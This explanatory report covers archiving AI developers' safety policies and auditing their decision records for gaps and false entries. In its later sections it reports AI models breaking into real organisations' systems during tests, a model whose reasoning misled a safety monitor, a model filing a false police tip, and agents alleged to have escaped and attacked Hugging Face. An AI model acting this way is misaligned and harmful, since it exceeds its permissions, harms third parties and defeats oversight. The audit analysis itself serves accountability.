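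*Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017), a post on the web-archiving researchers' blog WS-DL, demonstrates why it matters who operates an archive. A private archive called "Michael's Evil Wayback" captured a NASA page on carbon dioxide in July 2017. When readers opened the same capture in October, the content was different.

A person can also capture a page without using a web archive. The WACZ format packages WARC files with an index, so that anyone can replay the page on their own computer. Software can add a list of the files' hashes and sign it, and some tools add a timestamp. If someone later changes a file, its hash will no longer match the one in the signed list.

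But the signer could have altered the page before signing it, and the site's encrypted connection doesn't rule this out. The browser and the server share the keys that protect the page in transit, so the person who received the page could have forged a convincing record of it.

| Method | Who makes the copy? | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | A nonprofit library | Courts know it, and it supplies affidavits | Mixed dates; the site's owner can hide captures or, in the 2025 tests, change how they look |
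| Perma.cc | A university library | Independent of the Wayback Machine, and captures pages on request | Costs money after ten captures; in the 2025 tests, the site's owner could change how captures looked |
| Archive.today | An unknown operator | Static captures that the site's owner can't change later | Nobody to testify; evidence that its operators altered pages |
| Signed WACZ | The person saving the page | Keeps the original files and exposes later changes | Depends on that person's honesty before signing |

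Perma.cc released several patches after Kirchner and colleagues reported their attacks. The Internet Archive acknowledged the findings and discussed possible fixes with the researchers. The best combination for preserving a safety policy is the Wayback Machine, Perma.cc and a signed WACZ file.

A page saved in two archives is stronger evidence than a page saved in one, because an opponent would have to explain how both came to hold the same false text. In 2018 the television host Joy-Ann Reid suggested that hackers had added offensive posts to archived copies of her old blog. The Internet Archive found no sign of this. Journalists then found the disputed posts in the Library of Congress's collection and on archive.today. Rosenthal pointed out that the Library of Congress held a separately stored copy of the same original capture, while archive.today used different systems to capture and store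 pages. Archive.today's copy was therefore the stronger confirmation at the time.

### What to do on the day a policy changes

Someone who notices a change should save the page before contacting the company or posting about it, because the company may correct or remove the text within hours.

1. Ask the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc to capture the policy page. If the policy is a PDF, have them capture the PDF at its own address too.
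2. Do the same for the previous version and the page that lists the versions, if they are still online.
3. Open each capture and check that the changed passage is there. Pages that the Wayback Machine's crawlers collect can take three to ten hours to appear, according to Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*.
4. Download the original file in a private browser window without logging in, so that the site is less likely to personalise it. Save the response headers with it. The command-line program curl can save both.
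5. Record the page as a signed WACZ file with a browser extension such as ArchiveWeb.page.
6. Compute the SHA-256 hash of every file before opening it in an editor, because an editor may change the file when saving it.
7. List the hashes in a text file and have a timestamp service stamp that list. A qualified service is worth the cost if the dispute could reach a European court.
8. Write down who did all this, when and with what software. Keep the originals untouched and work only on copies.

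The headers may include a "Last-Modified" date, which can narrow down when the company changed the file. The company's server sets this date, so it shows only what the server reported.

A note for Aldmoor's new framework might look like this:

- Document: Aldmoor Safety Framework, version 2.2, PDF. Full web address attached.
- Saved by: T. Lindqvist, from a home connection in Malmö, Sweden, not logged in.
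- Time: June 16, 2026, 14:20 UTC.
- Method: Downloaded with curl. Exact command, software version and response headers attached.
- Server's date for the file: June 16, 2026, 13:52 UTC.
- Other copies: Wayback Machine at 14:24, Perma.cc at 14:31, signed WACZ file at 14:38.
- Hashes: SHA-256 for all files in the attached list. Qualified timestamp for the list at 14:45.
- Problems: The Perma.cc capture of the web page lacks the list of older versions. The PDF is complete.

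T. Lindqvist should include the last line even though it looks like a weakness. An opponent will probably find the missing list anyway, and mentioning it in the note makes the rest more believable. A screenshot can help readers see the change, but almost anyone can edit one, so it shouldn't be the only copy.

### Pages that no archive has

The Internet Archive's coverage is wide but far from complete. Its study *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) found that the Wayback Machine had captured 72% of a sample of web addresses. Another 18% of the sample, about a quarter of the addresses that still worked, had not been archived, so their contents could disappear for good. The study checked only whether addresses responded, not what the pages contained, so some of the 72% may be error notices or incomplete copies.

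A missing capture isn't evidence that a company hid something. The Internet Archive's help page warns that scripts can make a page hard to capture, and many corporate sites rely on them. The archive has also had problems. In October 2024, attackers stole login details for 31 million of its users and defaced its home page, as Kirchner and colleagues recount. In mid-2025, it captured many news sites' home pages far less often after some of its archiving projects broke down.

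Companies can also keep pages out of the archive. The Wayback Machine has long accepted removal requests from site owners. It also used to obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid, and applied it to old captures as well as new ones. After Reid disputed the blog posts, somebody added a robots.txt exclusion to her blog, and the Wayback Machine automatically hid every capture of it.

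The Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it was ignoring robots.txt on US government and military sites and hoped to do so more widely. Its help page still lists robots.txt as a reason for missing pages. But when Kirchner and colleagues requested captures of their own sites from eight archives, none obeyed robots.txt. A company that wants to stop requested captures may now have to block the crawlers directly, which is easy with the Wayback Machine because its network is recognisable.

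An AI developer may block crawlers for innocent reasons, such as reducing the load on its servers. It could still exempt its safety policies from the block, and if it wants outsiders to trust its policy history, it should itself request a capture of each new version.

### What a capture proves

A sound capture shows that a company's server sent a particular text to one visitor at a particular time. Two captures can show roughly when the text changed. If a June 14 capture of Aldmoor's page has the 50% threshold and a June 17 capture has the 60% threshold, Aldmoor changed the page between the two captures. The captures don't show when the board approved the change or whether the page contained something else in between.

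Captures also can't show whether Aldmoor followed its policy. A capture of version 2.1 from March 24, the day Aldmoor 4 was released, would prove that the company was promising added safeguards for any model that scored 50% or more. An investigator would need the company's own logs to find out whether the attack filter was running that day.

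## Checking a record for gaps and false entries

An auditor with access to Aldmoor's logs can recompute every hash and confirm that the last one matches the hash the company anchored. But somebody may have entered a false result in the first place, or made an important decision and never recorded it. Checking the hashes can't reveal either problem, because there is no earlier version to compare. To find them, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log.

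### Finding missing entries

Auditors of company accounts trace entries back to the evidence behind them to find false ones. They also start from events, such as deliveries, and look for the matching entries to find missing ones. An auditor who samples only from a log of decisions will not find the decisions left out of it.

Aldmoor numbers its entries, so a gap in the numbers would show that somebody had removed one. If the software assigns a number when staff start a test or ask for an approval, an abandoned test stays in the log as a number without a result, and the auditor can ask what happened. But a decision that nobody saved leaves no gap if the software assigns numbers only when staff save a finished entry.

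The auditor should also list every model version that anyone used during the year and look for the approval of each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine AI developers, warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit can be right about the best-known model and miss a riskier one. A developer also runs research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Price lists and cloud providers' catalogues show which models customers can use. For internal models, the auditor needs a list of what is running on the company's own servers.

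Another check, called compute accounting, compares the computing power a company used with the work it says it did. Suppose Aldmoor has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If they ran all month and the recorded work accounts for only 6.2 million, the unexplained million could include a training run that nobody disclosed. But if each task in the network-attack test occupies eight chips for four hours, all 200 tasks use 6,400 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the month's total, which is too little for compute accounting to detect. To find hidden tests, the auditor needs the list of jobs from the software that schedules work on the chips.

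Calendars and invoices are useful because the people who produce them are rarely thinking about the safety record. If a calendar shows that the safety committee met on March 12 and March 20 but the log mentions only the second meeting, the auditor can ask what the first was about. Aldmoor's release decision cites a two-day test by outside specialists, so an invoice for five days would suggest that some results are missing.

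Some entries also show that a later entry should exist. For example, M. Dudek's team had to finish a filter test by April 3, but the log has no result. The auditor could check the job list for early April and then ask Dudek. If the team got past the filter in 9% of attempts, above the 5% limit, Aldmoor should have disabled the model's network tools.

### Finding false entries

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), lists checks that suit a decision record. One is to compare each release with the numerical thresholds in the company's policy. For Aldmoor 4, the auditor would compare the 54% score with the 50% threshold in version 2.1 and confirm that the release decision included added safeguards. Another is to compare the hashes of the tested and released models. If they differ because of further training, as at Aldmoor,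 the auditor has to check the steps between the two versions.

The same paper suggests looking for decisions that the safety framework stopped or changed. If there are none in three years, the models may all have been safe, or staff may have been filling in the forms after deciding.

The auditor can also repeat an evaluation, but chance limits what this shows. If Aldmoor's model has a 54% chance of success on each of 200 independent tasks, the scores from two honestly reported runs will differ by more than ten percentage points about one time in 20. A rerun that scored 49% would therefore not prove that a reported score of 54% was false, but it could show that a reported score of 20% was.

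Interviews can reveal objections that staff left out of the log or softened. The auditor should choose the people, including some who have left the company, and speak to them without managers present. M. Dudek could confirm whether the log contains the whole objection. The auditor should also ask who else disagreed. A log of 200 decisions with no objections would be a reason for more interviews.

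A log can also accurately record reasoning that is itself misleading. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on.

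The company also tested new software that monitors models' reasoning for reckless behaviour. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the software to treat the setting as simulated. An auditor, human or automated, should give more weight to what a model did, such as uploading a file, than to the model's accompanying explanation.

### How many decisions to examine

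A large developer might record 200 decisions in a year, too many to examine closely. Suppose that 10 of them lack evidence and the auditor draws 30 at random. The auditor misses the problem only if all ten are among the 170 decisions left out. The first has a 170 in 200 chance of being there, the second 169 in 199, and so on:

- Chance of missing all ten = 170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191 ≈ 19%

The auditor therefore finds at least one of them in about 81% of such samples. The auditor would have to examine 51 decisions to raise that to 95%.

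A clean sample is only limited evidence that the rest of the record is sound. If 17 of the 200 decisions lacked evidence, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. If only one lacked evidence, the sample would have a 15% chance of including it. Since a single release could matter more than the other 199 decisions together, the auditor should examine every decision about a model near or above a threshold and draw a random sample from the rest.

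The auditor should obtain the anchored hash before drawing the sample, so that staff who learn which decisions were sampled can't add missing evidence unnoticed. This still tests only the decisions in the log.

### What each level of audit can conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes. Their cost estimates are very rough.

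| Level | Time and cost | Main access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
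| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, samples of logs, past incidents, staff across the company | The company followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant internal messages, detailed compute records | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
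| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company says, so a missing decision would probably go unnoticed. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors routinely read decision records. They can find sloppy work and selective reporting of favourable results, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

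Tamper-evident logs appear in the proposal only at AAL-4, where they cover the company's whole infrastructure. A sealed log of decisions is much simpler, and it would help an AAL-2 auditor because the company couldn't alter old entries undetected before the visit.

A company can also check itself through an internal audit team that reports to the board, so the team doesn't depend on the managers whose decisions it examines. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive files can then stay inside the company, and the specialists make the findings more credible to outsiders.

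The paper sorts the information auditors need into four types:

- Structural information, such as policies and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide.
- Procedural information, such as testing instructions, shows whether a control is well designed.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether staff follow the procedure.
- Technical information, such as logs and test results, shows whether the control works.

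An auditor who sees only a company's risk registers and incident-handling policies can approve a system that is mostly not followed in practice. The credit agency Equifax had both in 2017, but it left known flaws unpatched and attackers used them to break in.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could come three releases late. They also describe six- to eight-week reviews that a company could start after an incident.

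### Who has had an audit

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had outside reviews of limited scope. METR's review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss-120b relied on documents and didn't require access to the model's weights. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for a limited time and at a limited rate.

METR also reviewed the report in which Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage. It worked from written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions, and judged where the evidence was strong or weak. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the break-ins for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR deep access, but only to investigate those four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and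 employees can share confidential information with it.

None of these reviews was designed to check whether a company's record of release decisions was complete. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published an audit that checks this, though the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month.

### Logs that nobody read in time

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had assigned it to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions told it never to submit anything destructive but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

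Anthropic didn't find the tip in its own test logs until September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which links to a local television station's report. Anthropic told the police on October 7. The police found the tip in the website's records, where it was marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them (their statement is in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). They called the delay "unacceptable".

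Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. A tamper-evident log would not have shortened either period, because nobody had altered anything. The police could check Anthropic's account against their own records. Outsiders can't make the same check for the other affected organisations, because Anthropic's report on the incident, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), doesn't name them, partly at their request.

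A search can also miss part of the record. Before its July disclosure, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling files for METR, an outside group that had not yet read anything, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The company found no further cases as severe as the four it knew about. Nineteen days after publishing this result, it found the Philadelphia tip, which it considers much less serious. The result covered only cases as severe as the first four, so the transcripts could still have contained other unwanted behaviour. An auditor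 should therefore ask what a search was looking for before relying on its result.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published in August, describes software that blocks a model and alerts a human if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online. That software might not have caught the Philadelphia tip, because visiting real websites was part of the task.

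A developer should set a deadline for the first review of each log and record when that review happens. The auditor can then calculate the usual delay and list the logs that nobody has opened. Outside testers' records also help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the UK government's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, some of which affected real people and organisations. The institute had its own evidence and published its findings in August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment.

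### Keeping decisions out of the record

People can keep a conversation out of the record by using a channel that isn't recorded. In December 2021, the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage $125 million because employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email for almost three years and the firm had kept none of those messages. The employees included senior supervisors whose job was to enforce the record-keeping rule. In September 2022, 16 more firms agreed to pay a combined $1.1 billion. By November 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms in similar cases and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

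These firms had expensive archives for official email, and an inspector who checked only those would have found them in order. The 2022 cases drew on messages from the personal phones of a sample of employees. An auditor of an AI developer could ask for a contractual right to review such messages. Without that right, the auditor can look in the official record for signs of discussions held elsewhere, such as the phrase "as we discussed on Signal" or a difficult approval that nobody seems to have debated.

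An executive who approved a release by disappearing message might break no record-keeping rule, because an AI developer, unlike a broker, generally has no legal duty to keep such messages. The company should adopt its own rule that an approval has no effect until it is in the log, and have the release software check the log for the approval.

A company can also use legal privilege to hide a decision. In the United States, attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. Companies need this protection so that staff can ask whether a release would break the law. But some people copy a lawyer into an ordinary discussion so that the company can later withhold it. In August 2024, the judge in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business criticised the company for this practice and for deleting employees' chats after 24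 hours by default, though he imposed no sanctions.

Legal privilege protects a communication but not the facts in it. Aldmoor could withhold a lawyer's opinion on the release, but a score of 54% wouldn't become privileged just because somebody had emailed it to the lawyer. The auditor should ask for a list of withheld documents with their dates, authors and general subjects. If the list has 40 documents about one release and two about each of the others, the auditor can ask more questions about that release. The company may have a good reason to withhold the documents themselves, since disclosing legal advice to an outside auditor usually gives up the privilege.

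### Whether recording discourages frank debate

People may also say less when they know others will read their words. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was an unusually good test of this. Its interest-rate committee had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, but most members believed nobody kept a full transcript. In October 1993, they learned that transcripts existed, and the committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

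In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to measure which topics each member raised before and after the change. They expected newer members to react more strongly than experienced ones, because newcomers had more of a reputation to build, so they compared how much each group's behaviour changed. The effects of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as a new economic problem, should largely cancel out.

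They found both a benefit and a harm. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests that they had prepared better. When it debated what to do about interest rates, they engaged less in the back-and-forth, which suggests that they had become more cautious. Newer members also became more influential after the change, as measured by whether colleagues later took up the topics they had raised, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm.

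This evidence shows what people said, not whether the committee set better interest rates. It also can't fully measure a change that affected newcomers and veterans alike. Still, it makes it hard to argue either that records do no harm to debate or that the harm is a good enough reason not to keep them.

Delaying disclosure, the usual reply to this objection, may reduce the pressure without removing it. The Federal Reserve's newer members became more cautious even with a five-year delay. AI staff also change jobs often, so a tester might worry about how a future employer would read an old objection.

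A decision record doesn't need a transcript, however. Aldmoor's contains the objection, the reply and the vote, but not the rest of the discussion. Committee members could each write down their view before the meeting, so that a junior tester commits to an objection before hearing what the chief executive thinks. They could then argue freely and record only their final positions and their reasons for any change. An auditor could see the names immediately, and the public could see the reasons later, without names. But without a transcript, the auditor can't check what anyone said in the meeting and has to ask the people who were there.

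### Trade secrets, security and lawsuits

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of these records confidential. A log of biological tests could help someone build a weapon, and a detailed description of a filter could help attackers get past it. Competitors could learn about unreleased models from the dates alone.

These are reasons to control who reads the record and how. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving most auditors access only to governance documents, and having a few specialists examine technical files in a "clean room", a closed system from which nobody can copy data. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side protect its own information during an evaluation, though only on small systems that customers don't use.

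If a company still refuses access, the auditor should say so in the published report. Gomez and colleagues recommend offering only limited assurance when auditors can't see technical evidence. Brundage and colleagues go further and say auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses without an adequate reason, as auditors in other fields may do. Without such a rule, a company could be better off hiding a bad record than showing it.

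Litigation is the hardest objection to answer, because a candid record can hurt the company that keeps it. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI is partly about whether the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. The state will quote any earlier staff warning in the company's logs, but the logs could be OpenAI's best defence if they show that staff reviewed every alert and none pointed to an escape. A company deciding how much to record doesn't know whether its records will help or hurt it in court, and its lawyers may reasonably advise it to write less.

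US evidence rules add to this incentive. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records. If it deliberately destroys electronic ones to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. The rule doesn't apply to records that were never made. An executive therefore takes a serious legal risk by deleting a warning, but a much smaller one by asking staff to raise concerns only by phone. A law that required developers to record specific tests and approvals would narrow that difference, because a missing entry would itself be a violation.
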